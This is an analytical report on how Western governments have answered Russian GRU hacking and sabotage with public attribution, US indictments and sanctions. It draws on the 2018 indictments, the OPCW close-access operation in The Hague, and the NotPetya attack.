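# Indictments, sanctions and public attribution as responses to GRU sabotage

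## The GRU's units and the three responses

The GRU, formally the Main Directorate of the General Staff, is Russia's military intelligence service. It is separate from the country's two civilian services: the FSB, which deals mainly with domestic security, and the SVR, which spies abroad. The GRU also spies, but it runs saboteurs and assassins too. Western governments hold it responsible for power cuts in Ukraine, the theft of Democratic Party emails during the 2016 US election, and the attempted murder with a nerve agent of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, in the English city of Salisbury in 2018.

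The officers behind these operations mostly live in Russia, where no Western police force can arrest them. Since 2018 governments have therefore relied heavily on three measures short of force. They state publicly which service or unit was responsible, US prosecutors charge its officers, and sanctions authorities freeze assets and ban travel.

### Three units and a neighbour

Russian military units have five-digit numbers, and three of these recur in almost every case. The titles and descriptions in the table follow the UK government's *Profile* (2025), a factsheet on GRU cyber operations that accompanied British sanctions in July 2025.

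| Unit | Official title | Common names | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26165 | 85th Main Special Service Centre | APT28, Fancy Bear | Stealing information, sometimes leaking it |
| 74455 | Main Centre for Special Technologies | Sandworm, APT44 | Destructive attacks on infrastructure and industrial controls |
| 29155 | 161st Specialist Training Centre | Cadet Blizzard (its hackers only) | Assassination and explosions; more recently data destruction and leaks |

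Unit 26165 mainly collects intelligence. It hacked the German parliament in 2015, and in 2017 it leaked more than 21,000 emails linked to Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the French presidential election. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, its hackers targeted supply lines and broke into private cameras near ports, stations and border crossings to track foreign aid entering Ukraine. *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies*, published by the US cyber agency CISA, describes that campaign as "cyber espionage-oriented". The unit has also done damage, and the British factsheet lists an operation to sabotage the French broadcaster TV5 Monde in 2015.

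Unit 74455 specialises in destructive attacks. In 2015 it cut power to 230,000 people in Ukraine for one to six hours, and a year later it blacked out a fifth of Kyiv for more than an hour. It released NotPetya, the malware that spread around the world in 2017, and in 2018 it sabotaged computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a wiper, a type of malware that deletes data. Ukraine's security service also blames the unit for an attack in December 2023 on Kyivstar, a telephone company with 24 million customers.

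Unit 29155 dates to 1963, and its early members were intelligence handlers and special forces men, according to The Cipher Brief's *A Russian Intel Unit's Journey from Hit Squad to Geek Squad*, which draws on a report by the Royal United Services Institute in London. The UK government links the unit to the 2014 explosions at the Vrbětice ammunition depot in Czechia and to the Salisbury poisoning. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, traces the unit's hackers to a lone operator in 2012, while FBI, CISA and NSA's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Target US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2024) covers operations from 2020 onwards and treats these hackers as separate from the established GRU groups. British officials describe them as young recruits under seasoned handlers, "ill-disciplined and haphazard" in their operations. The unit's cyber division also recruited outside the army,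 working with criminals and with a company called IMPULS to find hackers at Russian universities, according to the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (July 2026).

The units divide their work less strictly than the table suggests. When Unit 26165 stole athletes' medical records from anti-doping agencies in 2016, Unit 74455 acquired and ran the online accounts that published them. Both units later tried to hack organisations investigating the poisoning carried out by Unit 29155. Even the British government is unsure whether Unit 29155 coordinates its own hacking with the other two.

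FSB Centre 16, or military unit 71330, is not part of the GRU and answers to a different command. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* describes it as the FSB's signals intelligence arm, and the Australian Signals Directorate lists Berserk Bear and Dragonfly among its common names. The two services are easy to confuse because on 13 July 2026 the UK and the EU blamed Centre 16 for an attack on Poland's energy system and, in the same announcements, sanctioned GRU officers. Attributing that attack to the GRU would wrongly suggest that seven years of measures against the GRU had failed to prevent it. The nicknames companies give these groups add to the confusion, and the Australian agency and its partners warn that the nicknames may not match the agencies' own understanding of who did what.

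### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage here means destroying or disabling systems or property, not spying or leaking. The American agencies' advisory of September 2024 made the same distinction. It listed three aims for Unit 29155's hackers: espionage, reputational harm through theft and leakage, and "systematic sabotage caused by the destruction of data", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Russian Military Cyber Actors Targeting Critical Infrastructure Sector* (2024).

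By this definition, the Ukrainian blackouts and the Vrbětice explosions are sabotage, but the theft of the Democratic Party's emails is not, however much harm it did. The attack on Kyivstar also counts, because an outage need not be permanent. Cases where spying prepares for violence are harder to classify. On 15 March 2022, Unit 26165 carried out online reconnaissance of civilian shelters in Mariupol, and a Russian strike hit the city's theatre the next day. The reconnaissance was still espionage, because it was the strike that caused the destruction. The distinction matters for judging results, since a government could in principle deter the GRU from sabotaging power grids without changing its spying.

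### From technical evidence to a public statement

Public attribution is a government's open statement that a named state, service or unit carried out an operation. Investigators start with the traces intruders leave, such as malicious code, server addresses and login records. They compare these with traces from earlier break-ins, then group incidents that share tools and habits and name the group. At this stage they have not yet identified who was responsible.

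Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes between tracing an attack to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. Computer forensics can do much to identify the machine. Linking that machine to an office in Moscow usually takes other evidence, and Lin lists human sources, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics. Some uncertainty remains at every level, which analysts express as a degree of confidence. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, by the security company Sophos, adapts the scale used by US intelligence agencies. It reserves "high confidence" for judgements based on consistent, high-quality reporting from several sources, with few gaps, though these judgements can still be wrong.

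Someone must then decide whether to publish, which Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, treat as a complex decision in its own right, with many trade-offs. A detailed statement warns potential victims and persuades more people than a vague one, but it may also expose the source by showing the GRU how it was caught.

WhisperGate, a wiper that Unit 29155 set loose on Ukrainian government systems shortly before the invasion, shows how slowly the process can run. The attack began on 13 January 2022. In May 2022 Britain and its allies blamed the GRU as a whole. Only on 5 September 2024, almost 32 months after the attack, did they name the unit, a step that Security on Screen's *NCSC and allies uncover Russian military unit carrying out cyber attacks* presented as new. (The British factsheet of 2025 gives 2022 as the year in which the UK attributed WhisperGate to Unit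 29155. The announcement from 2024 is the better guide, and the factsheet's other attribution dates deserve some caution.)

Governments differ in how much evidence they publish when they attribute an operation. The think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official public political attribution of cyber operations* found that only some official attributions mention evidence or give a probability, although they have grown more specific and states increasingly coordinate them. The July 2026 *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*, issued by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), is a representative example. It identifies Centre 16, lists the countries attacked and the kinds of target, and appeals to the United Nations framework for state behaviour in cyberspace, but it contains no technical evidence. Readers must trust the governments or look for proof elsewhere.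 For GRU cases, the fullest public accounts have often come from American prosecutors.

### Charging people who will not come to court

An indictment is a formal criminal charge by a US grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens who hear the prosecutors' evidence in private. The accused has no lawyer in the room. At least 12 jurors must find probable cause that the person committed the crime, which is a much lower standard than proof of guilt.

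Prosecutors also need a link to the United States. *United States of America v Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* charged seven GRU officers in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania in October 2018. Part of that link was Westinghouse, a nuclear energy company near Pittsburgh whose internet traffic all ran through servers in the district. The grand jury charged that one officer, Ivan Yermakov, researched the company and its staff in December 2014, and that on 10 December he and others registered a fake login page whose address had a "q" in place of the "g" in the company's name. At least five employees received emails that linked to the page and were disguised as routine messages from their own mail server.

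This level of detail, down to individual officers, dates and street addresses, sets an indictment apart from a diplomatic statement. The offences are ordinary crimes, such as conspiracy, computer intrusion, wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering, so prosecutors do not have to show that Russia broke international law.

Prosecutors filed the Morenets indictment under seal. Sealing an indictment gives the police a chance to arrest a suspect who travels without knowing of the charge. Once prosecutors decide that publicity is more useful than surprise, they ask the court to lift the seal, and the FBI issues wanted notices. The case usually stops there, because Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens and American federal courts do not try defendants who have never appeared before them. The warrant stays in force, so the accused still risks arrest in any country willing to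 hand him over.

When an indictment does not lead to a trial, no defence lawyer tests the evidence. In 2024 the United States charged six people over Unit 29155's hacking, including Amin Stigal, who was 19 when he was indicted. He called the charges "complete nonsense and lies", and The Insider found no digital evidence that he had taken part in the unit's operations. This does not clear him, as prosecutors may hold material that journalists cannot see. SecurityWeek reported that he was still at large, and whether he took part will remain unresolved unless he stands trial.

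### What a sanctions listing forbids

Designation, which the EU calls listing, means adding a person or body to a sanctions list. It requires no jury or trial. In Britain, a minister can act on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a phrase used in the British foreign ministry's *Sanctions Notice* (FCDO, 2026). The EU has its own legal tests, and its courts can annul a listing.

EU sanctions usually combine an asset freeze with a travel ban. According to the EEAS's *Russian hybrid threats*, the freeze covers whatever the listed person owns within the EU's reach, and EU citizens and companies are forbidden to provide them with funds or economic resources. Listed individuals also may not enter or pass through the EU. A bank in Paris must block a listed officer's account and a hosting firm in Helsinki must refuse to rent the officer a server, but a Russian bank can go on paying the officer's salary.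 An officer with no savings abroad and no plans to travel may lose almost nothing directly.

Sanctions listings have more effect on people and firms that need Western suppliers. Britain's June 2026 designations covered GRU officers and suspected front companies that were buying technology with both civilian and military uses (FCDO, *List of Russia sanctions designations, 16 June 2026*, 2026). The choice of legal regime also affects what measures can follow. In November 2026 the EU listed a Moscow propaganda contractor for a second time, under a newer regime. Martin noted that the practical effects resembled those of the earlier listing, but that the newer regime could also support bans on dealings in servers and network equipment (*EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*, 2026).

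The EU can publicly blame a body without sanctioning it. In July 2026 it blamed Centre 16 for sabotage, but OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* pointed out that the centre itself was not added to that day's sanctions list.

### How the measures should work

Governments describe their aims in broad terms. The UK government's *Profile* (2025) refers, on the page that introduces its GRU factsheet, to sending "a clear message that we know what Russia is doing". For the EU, the EEAS's *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) refers to raising costs, disrupting the network that enables the attacks and holding people accountable. These aims involve several distinct mechanisms, and each measure relies on different ones.

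Lin argues that deterrence in cyberspace is possible because an attacker can never be sure of staying hidden. But deterrence can only affect future decisions, so exposure must also have consequences for someone who has a say in the next operation. That is a reason to sanction commanders as well as hackers, as Britain did in July 2026 when it listed three senior GRU leaders. A public statement alone is unlikely to deter a service that expects exposure and does not mind it. The Congressional Research Service (2021) reported that observers saw in the GRU's hackers an apparent willingness to mount brazen operations, sometimes with questionable secrecy, which suggests that the GRU may be such a service.

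Exposure can help even when the GRU does not care about its reputation. Once defenders know the malware and the servers, they can block them, and the unit must spend time building replacements. An officer whose name and photograph are public is also less useful abroad. This matters most in close-access operations, where officers travel to the target and break into its networks from nearby, often through hotel Wi-Fi. Unit 26165 sent such teams to Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne in 2016. Travel bans and arrest warrants also make it harder for officers to work abroad, and asset freezes make it harder to move money and buy equipment. These measures can do much less against a hacker who never leaves Moscow.

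The two remaining aims concern audiences other than the GRU. Joint statements commit allies to a shared account of what happened and make it harder for Russia to dismiss the charge as one country's grudge. In 2025 the British foreign ministry claimed that the largest international coalition yet had backed a British action of this kind (FCDO, *Profile*, 2025). Governments also want to put on record which conduct they regard as unacceptable, so that their silence is not taken as consent. Success here appears in how other states behave over years, and it is hard to measure.

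Much of the confusion about results comes from treating deterrence and disruption as the same thing. Disruption makes an operation harder to carry out, while deterrence persuades the people behind it not to try again. A small case from outside sabotage shows the difference. In December 2025 Britain designated Euromore and Golos, two websites that, according to leaked reports, received money from a foundation Estonia describes as a GRU front. The designation disrupted both sites, which stopped operating regularly. But by May 2026 Britain was designating two new sites, Euroview and Govorit, built to carry on the same work, according to the UK government's *New UK action against foreign information warfare*.

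## The two indictments of 2018 and the GRU team caught in The Hague

On 13 July 2018 a grand jury in Washington charged twelve GRU officers over the theft and publication of Democratic Party emails during the 2016 US presidential election. On 4 October the US Justice Department announced charges against seven GRU officers. Dutch military intelligence had caught four of the seven that April, in a hotel car park beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Both cases concern spying and leaking more than sabotage, but governments later used the same methods against the GRU's saboteurs. One of the four officers caught in The Hague also reportedly went on to run Unit 74455, the most destructive of the GRU's hacking units.

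### The twelve officers

Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the election, brought the July case. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) places nine of the accused in Unit 26165 and three in Unit 74455. Mueller's team charged both commanders, Viktor Netyksho and Colonel Aleksandr Osadchuk, along with department heads and the junior officers who wrote the malware and sent the phishing emails. Unit 26165 did most of the hacking, and Unit 74455 helped publish the stolen documents through two invented identities, a website called DCLeaks and a supposed Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0.

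The first count, against eleven of the twelve, is conspiracy under section 371 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. The crimes they allegedly conspired to commit fall under section 1030, the main American computer-crime statute, which covers entering computers without authorisation to take information and sending code that damages them. The same eleven face eight counts of aggravated identity theft, one for each victim whose username and password they allegedly used, and one count of conspiring to launder money. The twelfth man, Anatoliy Kovalev of Unit 74455, appears only in the last count, alongside Osadchuk. It concerns the hacking of election offices and their suppliers. (Prosecutors charged Kovalev again in 2020, over NotPetya.)

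Prosecutors said in the US Department of Justice's press release, *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, that they were not alleging that any American had knowingly taken part or that the hacking had changed the vote count.

### How much the investigators knew

The grand jury described the operation in detail, including individual emails. On 19 March 2016 Senior Lieutenant Aleksey Lukashev allegedly sent the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign a message that looked like a Google security warning. It told him to change his password through a link, which led to a site the GRU had built. Within two days Lukashev and his colleagues had copied more than 50,000 emails.

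In April an employee of the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives, entered her password after clicking on a similar link. The officers used the password to install a spying program called X-Agent on at least ten of the committee's computers, and from there they reached the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC). X-Agent sent keystrokes and screenshots to a server in Arizona that the GRU had leased. On 14 April the officers used X-Agent to watch one employee over the course of eight hours. The investigators also knew which officer had upgraded the server's software on 30 May, and that on 20 June, after a security company had disabled X-Agent, the officers spent more than seven hours trying to reconnect to it.

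The most damaging detail is a set of searches made on 15 June 2016, the day after the DNC announced that Russian government hackers had broken into its network. Between 4.19 and 4.56 p.m. Moscow time, officers logged in to a Moscow server run by the Russian military's Unit 74455 and searched for English phrases including "some hundred sheets" and "worldwide known". At 7.02 p.m. Guccifer 2.0, who posed as a Romanian, published his first blog post, in which he used both phrases and claimed to have hacked the DNC alone.

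American investigators could have obtained much of this with court orders, because the officers relied on American companies for servers, social media accounts and payment processing. Even the evidence of the searches might have come from a search company's logs rather than the Moscow server. Court orders are a less likely source for the officers' job titles, the chain of command, or the GRU's nickname for Unit 74455's building, the "Tower", which suggests that intelligence agencies contributed. Prosecutors did not explain how they tied each action to a named man, so outsiders cannot check that step.

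The officers used bitcoin to hide their identities, but their payments helped investigators connect their operations. Every bitcoin payment appears on a public ledger, which identifies payer and recipient only by strings of characters called addresses. An investigator who learns who controls one address can follow the money to others. The officers allegedly laundered the equivalent of more than $95,000, some of it in bitcoin that they had "mined", or earned by lending computing power to the network. Money from one address connected DCLeaks, which claimed to be run by American activists, to Guccifer 2.0, who claimed to be a lone Romanian. On 14 March 2016 the officers used some of it to buy a VPN account, which conceals a user's location. On 28 April they spent the rest on a server in Malaysia, which hosted the DCLeaks website in June. On 6 July they used the VPN to log in to Guccifer 2.0's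 Twitter account.

The indictment also offers early evidence of how the GRU reacted to being caught. When the DNC accused Russia in June 2016, the officers invented Guccifer 2.0 and kept hacking. In August the FBI circulated an alert about the breach of a state election board, from which Kovalev and his colleagues had allegedly taken data on about 500,000 voters. Kovalev responded by deleting his search history, but by late October the same group was probing county election websites in Georgia, Iowa and Florida. Shortly before the vote it sent more than 100 malicious emails to people running elections in Florida. Nobody had yet named or charged the officers, so this is evidence of how they responded to warnings, not to indictments.

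The charges came three days before Donald Trump was due to meet Vladimir Putin in Helsinki. Dark Reading's *Mueller Probe Yields Hacking Indictments for 12 Russian Military Officers* (2018) noted that Trump had promised to raise election meddling there. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the indictment as an attempt to spoil the meeting. In Helsinki, Putin denied that the Russian state had interfered. He offered to have Russian investigators question the twelve with Mueller's staff in the room, if the United States would question American officials whom Russia accused of crimes on the same terms. The White House rejected the offer.

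### Four men and a hire car

By then the Dutch had caught the team in The Hague but had not announced it. In April 2018 the OPCW was examining chemical attacks in Syria and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal the month before. Phishing emails to the organisation had failed, according to The Register (2018), and the GRU sent people instead.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague* contains a day-by-day account of the operation by Major General Onno Eichelsheim, then head of the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD). On Tuesday 10 April four men flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy employee met them at the airport. Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov, whose passport numbers differed by a single digit, were the hackers. Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin came to support them.

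The next day Sotnikov and Minin hired a Citroën C3, and the MIVD noticed the group during its regular counter-intelligence work. Information from a partner service helped the Dutch recognise that the group was preparing a close-access operation. By 12 April the Dutch knew that the OPCW was the target.

On Friday 13 April the men parked the car at the Marriott Hotel, whose car park borders the OPCW's grounds, with the boot facing the headquarters. In the car they had set up equipment for intercepting Wi-Fi traffic and collecting users' login details, with an antenna hidden under a jacket. They could control it from a laptop or over a mobile connection. The equipment was running when the MIVD stepped in at 4:45 that afternoon. The four tried to disable some of their devices. Dutch officers kept the equipment and put the men on a flight to Moscow the same day.

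Eichelsheim credited the men with "a considerable degree of security awareness". They carried many separate phones and had thrown away the rubbish from their hotel room elsewhere. Yet Morenets had the receipt for a taxi that had taken him to the airport in Moscow from a street behind Unit 26165's barracks. Some of the men's phones had first connected to a network on 9 April, through the mast nearest to those barracks. Clingendael Spectator's *Heads rolling at the GRU* listed the case as one of three failed GRU operations under the heading "Sloppy tradecraft".

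The team's worst mistake was to bring equipment it had used before, which gave the Dutch evidence of three earlier operations. Serebriakov's laptop contained a photograph of him with a Russian athlete at the 2016 Olympics in Brazil. Its logs showed that he had been in Lausanne in September 2016 and in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017, in a district with many of the government bodies investigating the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. By catching the team, the Dutch also prevented an operation in Switzerland. The team had train tickets there for 17 April, and Serebriakov had been reading about a laboratory in Spiez that analysed samples for the OPCW.

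### Expelled, not arrested

The four carried diplomatic passports, but the Netherlands had not accredited them as diplomats, so they had no immunity there and Dutch police could have arrested them. Eichelsheim himself decided to send them home instead. He explained in NL Times' *Intelligence service boss wanted Russian spies out of NL* (2018) that this was a counter-intelligence operation with no police investigation behind it, and that he wanted to end the threat to the OPCW as fast as possible. His service usually put such people on a plane home without their equipment.

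Ministers gave further reasons for not arresting the men. Prime Minister Mark Rutte argued that escorting them straight to the border had allowed the service to seize and study their belongings, the news site Nordot reported. Defence minister Ank Bijleveld said an arrest requires an offence, and the Dutch had stopped the men before they committed one. Willemijn Aerdts, an intelligence specialist at Leiden University, said in the BBC's *Russia cyber-plots* that the intelligence services have no power of arrest and would have had to inform the police. She thought the decision was probably partly political.

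Rutte's reason is hard to follow because police also seize a suspect's belongings, though an intelligence service can study them without having to show a defence lawyer what it found. Bijleveld's seems stronger than the later American charges suggest. The charges against the two hackers drew heavily on Rio and Lausanne, and the Dutch connected the men to those places by examining the equipment after the four had gone. The United States also did not ask the Dutch for legal assistance until August. To hold the men in April, Dutch prosecutors would have needed their own case, based on the events of one afternoon in a car park.

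The decision still troubled some members of parliament. In a debate that December, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Spionage door Rusland*, the Christian Democrat Hanneke Bruins Slot asked why the government had not considered arresting the men, prosecuting them or extraditing them to the United States. For a few hours, the Dutch had held two hackers whom the United States would soon charge but could not arrest.

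### The announcements of 4 October

The Dutch kept the operation secret for almost six months. On 6 August the US Justice Department asked Dutch prosecutors for help with a criminal investigation into Russian hacking. According to Bijleveld's letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), the prosecutors provided information from an official MIVD report and opened their own inquiry. She said the Dutch announced the operation when they did because the American charges would make the details public anyway.

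Bijleveld called it "highly unusual" for the Netherlands to reveal a counter-intelligence operation. She said the government did so to tell the GRU to stop, to hamper it by showing how it worked, and, as her letter put it, to make it harder for these officers to operate internationally. The first aim is deterrence, and the other two are disruption.

At the press conference Eichelsheim presented a 35-page set of slides, which the Dutch Ministry of Defence published with *GRU close access cyber operation against OPCW* (2018). The slides showed the passports, the men at the airport, the equipment in the boot and the taxi receipt. The British minister Sir Alan Duncan was also due to appear, but his flight was cancelled, so Britain's ambassador, Peter Wilson, stood in for him. Wilson said the operation in Malaysia had targeted the attorney general's office and the police as well as the MH17 investigation.

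Earlier that day, the UK government had announced in *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* that several hacking groups known around the world by other names were the GRU. It blamed the service for four attacks, whose targets included the US Democratic Party, a small British television network, and firms in Russia and Ukraine. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, attached a level of confidence to its judgements and published technical traces of Unit 26165's malware. The British material consisted mostly of assessments, which gained some credibility from the photographs the Dutch published the same day.

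Australia also accused the GRU, according to DW's *UK, Australia blame Russia for global cyberattacks* (2018). Canada said "with high confidence" that Russia was behind the hacking of its sports ethics centre and of the World Anti-Doping Agency in Montreal. *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018), a later letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministries of Foreign Affairs and Defence, reports that the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief issued a joint statement of concern, and that NATO's secretary general declared solidarity with the Dutch and British decision to hold Russia responsible. The Dutch foreign ministry summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires. None of these statements imposed a penalty, and the EU did not put the four men on a sanctions list until 2020.

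Russian officials gave inconsistent accounts. DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018) reported the same day that Maria Zakharova of the foreign ministry had called the accusations "big fantasies". Her minister, Sergei Lavrov, later insisted that the four had been on a "routine visit", which acknowledged their presence in The Hague, according to DutchNews.nl (2018). Pro-government newspapers wrote of Western "spy mania", and the BBC reported from Moscow that accusation, denial and mockery had become a familiar routine.

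### The seven officers, Rio and Lausanne

The American charges came that afternoon. Prosecutors in Pittsburgh had filed them under seal the day before, as the court's stamp on a copy of the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018) shows. Three of the accused, Ivan Yermakov, Artem Malyshev and Dmitriy Badin, were already defendants in the July case. The other four were the men caught in The Hague. The two cases cover sixteen people in total, charged largely under the same statutes.

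| Charge (section of Title 18) | July 2018, Washington: 12 accused | October 2018, Pittsburgh: 7 accused |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to commit computer crimes (371, 1030) | 2 counts: one against 11 officers, one against 2 | 1 count, all 7 |
| Aggravated identity theft (1028A) | 8 counts, 11 officers | 2 counts, 5 officers |
| Conspiracy to launder money (1956) | 1 count, 11 officers | 1 count, all 7 |
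| Conspiracy to commit wire fraud (1349) | None | 1 count, all 7 |
| Wire fraud (1343) | None | 5 counts, Yermakov only |

Wire fraud is the main addition. It covers schemes to obtain property by deception over electronic communications, which fairly describes phishing for passwords. The computer-crime conspiracy charge carries a maximum sentence of five years, while the wire fraud and money-laundering charges each carry up to twenty, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*.

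Apart from the phishing of Westinghouse, the case mostly concerns sport. In July 2016 an investigator appointed by the World Anti-Doping Agency reported that the Russian state had sabotaged drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Sports bodies then barred 111 Russian athletes from the Summer Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* of October 2018 describes what the GRU did in response, and explains how a close-access operation works better than any other public document.

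Morenets and Serebriakov were in Rio from 13 to 19 August 2016 to get into Wi-Fi networks used by anti-doping officials. Yermakov supported them remotely. He researched a hotel chain where the officials were staying, and within minutes he was looking up the routers in some of its hotels and ways to break the routers' passwords. On 19 August, about 15 hours before the pair flew home, an anti-doping official from the International Olympic Committee logged in from Brazil to the database that holds athletes' test results and medical exemptions. The GRU captured the password and used it to read the records open to that account. On 29 August and 6 September, GRU officers exported large amounts of data from the agency's networks.

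The pair arrived in Lausanne on 18 September 2016, during an anti-doping conference, and Serebriakov took a room in the conference hotel. The next day they broke into the hotel's Wi-Fi and through it into the laptop of a senior official from the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport. On 20 September the official happened to check his sent mail and found a message he had not written. It ended with a faulty imitation of his phone's signature line, which read "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen." By then colleagues of the two men were using his password to enter the centre's network in Canada. They remained in the network until 24 October, when the centre took it offline.

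US officials described these trips as a fallback for when remote hacking had failed or had yielded too little access. That explanation fits Rio less well than The Hague, because Morenets first travelled to Rio from 10 to 19 July, before the phishing of anti-doping staff began in August. The GRU seems to have planned from the start to be in Rio for an event that would bring many targets into a few hotels.

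Unit 74455 then published the stolen records, some of them altered, on its accounts under the name "Fancy Bears' Hack Team". The leaks exposed private information about nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, and the hackers contacted about 186 reporters to promote them. When the Justice Department announced the charges, the FBI also seized the two web addresses that had carried the leaks. The seizure was the only measure that day that directly took anything from the GRU, and it came more than two years after the first leak.

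### From one name to 305

Publishing names let people outside government check the story and add to it. The Moscow taxi firm confirmed to the BBC that Morenets's receipt was genuine. Bellingcat, which investigates using public and leaked data, looked for him in a Russian vehicle database and found a car registered to the address of Unit 26165's barracks. It then searched for that address and found 305 people with cars registered there.

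The first result independently supported the Dutch account. The second was potentially far more damaging to the GRU. Governments had named seven officers that day, and the careless practice of registering cars at a barracks now pointed to hundreds of possible colleagues. The registrations did not prove that anyone was a hacker, and some of the 305 people listed may have been drivers, clerks or former staff. But any border service could compare the list with visa applications, and a GRU officer on it who wanted to travel under his own name would have to assume that one had done so.

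### Serebriakov's promotion, and close-access work after 2018

Neither set of charges had much visible effect at first. The people behind the Fancy Bears name were still exchanging emails with reporters on 20 July 2018, a week after the grand jury charged both units' commanders. A week is too short to judge deterrence, but nobody seems to have ordered an immediate stop. The October indictment does not show that Yermakov, Malyshev and Badin ignored the July charges, because the hacking it attributes to them took place between 2014 and early 2017.

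In 2018 Serebriakov was a section chief and deputy head of a directorate in Unit 26165. After 4 October anyone could look up his face, his passport and much of his travel history. In March 2023 Wired reported, citing an unnamed Western intelligence source, that he had become head of Sandworm, Unit 74455, the previous year. If that is right and he kept the post, he was in charge when the unit allegedly attacked the Ukrainian telephone company Kyivstar in December 2023.

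Exposure had probably ended the officer's usefulness for work that required travel abroad, as the Dutch intended. It does not seem to have hurt his standing with his superiors, and a commander can work from Moscow. It may even have made him more available for such a job, although nothing public shows that this is why he got it. Exposing him did not prevent the GRU from using his experience, which, by Wired's account, it then applied to sabotage.

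It is harder to tell what happened to close-access work as a whole. Bijleveld said the Netherlands does not normally publish such cases, and another service that caught a similar team might expel it without saying so publicly. One later case shows that the GRU still wanted people inside international organisations in The Hague. In June 2022 the Dutch civilian intelligence service, AIVD (2022), announced that it had stopped a Russian intelligence officer who was due to start an internship at the International Criminal Court, which was investigating possible war crimes in Ukraine. He was an "illegal", an officer who lives abroad under an invented identity with no visible link to Russia. The internship would have given him access to the court's building and computer systems. The case is weak evidence of how the GRU responded to the events of 2018, because such an identity usually takes years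 to build and his may well have predated them.

A different case looks more like adaptation. In November 2024 the American security company Volexity reported that hackers it identified as APT28, the GRU's Unit 26165, had remotely joined an organisation's Wi-Fi network in early 2022. They had some employees' passwords but could not use them over the internet, because the organisation's online services required a second proof of identity. Its Wi-Fi did not, so the hackers broke into a nearby organisation, found a computer there with a wireless adapter, and used it to connect to the target. That computer served the same purpose as the antenna in the Citroën, so the hackers did not need to send a team that could be caught.

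## NotPetya and the charges against six Sandworm officers

On 27 June 2017 Unit 74455, the GRU's sabotage unit, released malware that researchers named NotPetya. It disabled computers across Ukraine and then spread to companies and hospitals in other countries. Western governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, and the US Treasury announced sanctions a month later. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six of the unit's officers over NotPetya and a series of other attacks. This indictment dealt mostly with sabotage, unlike the two from 2018, which were mostly about spying and leaking.

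### Malware disguised as ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. NotPetya imitated an existing ransomware strain called Petya and displayed a note asking for $300 in bitcoin. The officers could not restore the files even if a victim paid, so the demand was a sham and NotPetya was in practice a wiper.

Most of the public detail about the operation comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment of October 2020. The officers reached their first victims through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian businesses used to send tax information to the government. They gained access to the program's code and tampered with its updates on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June 2017. The April version collected the registration numbers of the organisations that installed it, so the officers could see whose networks they had entered. On 27 June, the eve of Ukraine's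 Constitution Day, they diverted traffic from the update server to a server they controlled in France. For just over three hours, computers that requested an update received NotPetya.

The malware then spread by itself, stealing usernames and passwords from each computer and using them to log in to others on the same network. If that failed, it used EternalBlue or EternalRomance, two tools that exploit software flaws to enter a computer without a password. The US National Security Agency had developed both tools, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked them (Fry and Rebo, *Summary*, 2020).

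NotPetya first infected Heritage Valley, a hospital group near Pittsburgh, about two hours after the officers began sending out the malware, through a connection to another infected organisation. Within hours, staff at two hospitals and 78 smaller sites could not open patient lists, medical histories or laboratory results. The group's cardiology, radiology and surgery computer systems were down for about a week, and some administrative systems for almost a month.

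The officers do not seem to have targeted the hospitals. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks* named Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors as the main targets and attributed the wider spread to the malware's "indiscriminate design". American prosecutors accused the officers of disregarding the consequences for bystanders.

### What it cost

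The most quoted estimate of NotPetya's worldwide damage is $10 billion. The Record's *US offering $10 million for info on Russian military hackers* attributes it to US officials. The figure appears to come from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to President Trump, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The calculation behind it is not public.

The losses of a few large victims are better documented. FedEx spent about $400 million responding to and recovering from the attack on its subsidiary TNT Express. A large American drug maker, which prosecutors did not name, spent more than $500 million, and Heritage Valley spent more than $2 million. The "nearly $1 billion" in the Justice Department's announcement is the total for these three victims. The shipping company Maersk lost another $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was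 Russian military operation* (2018).

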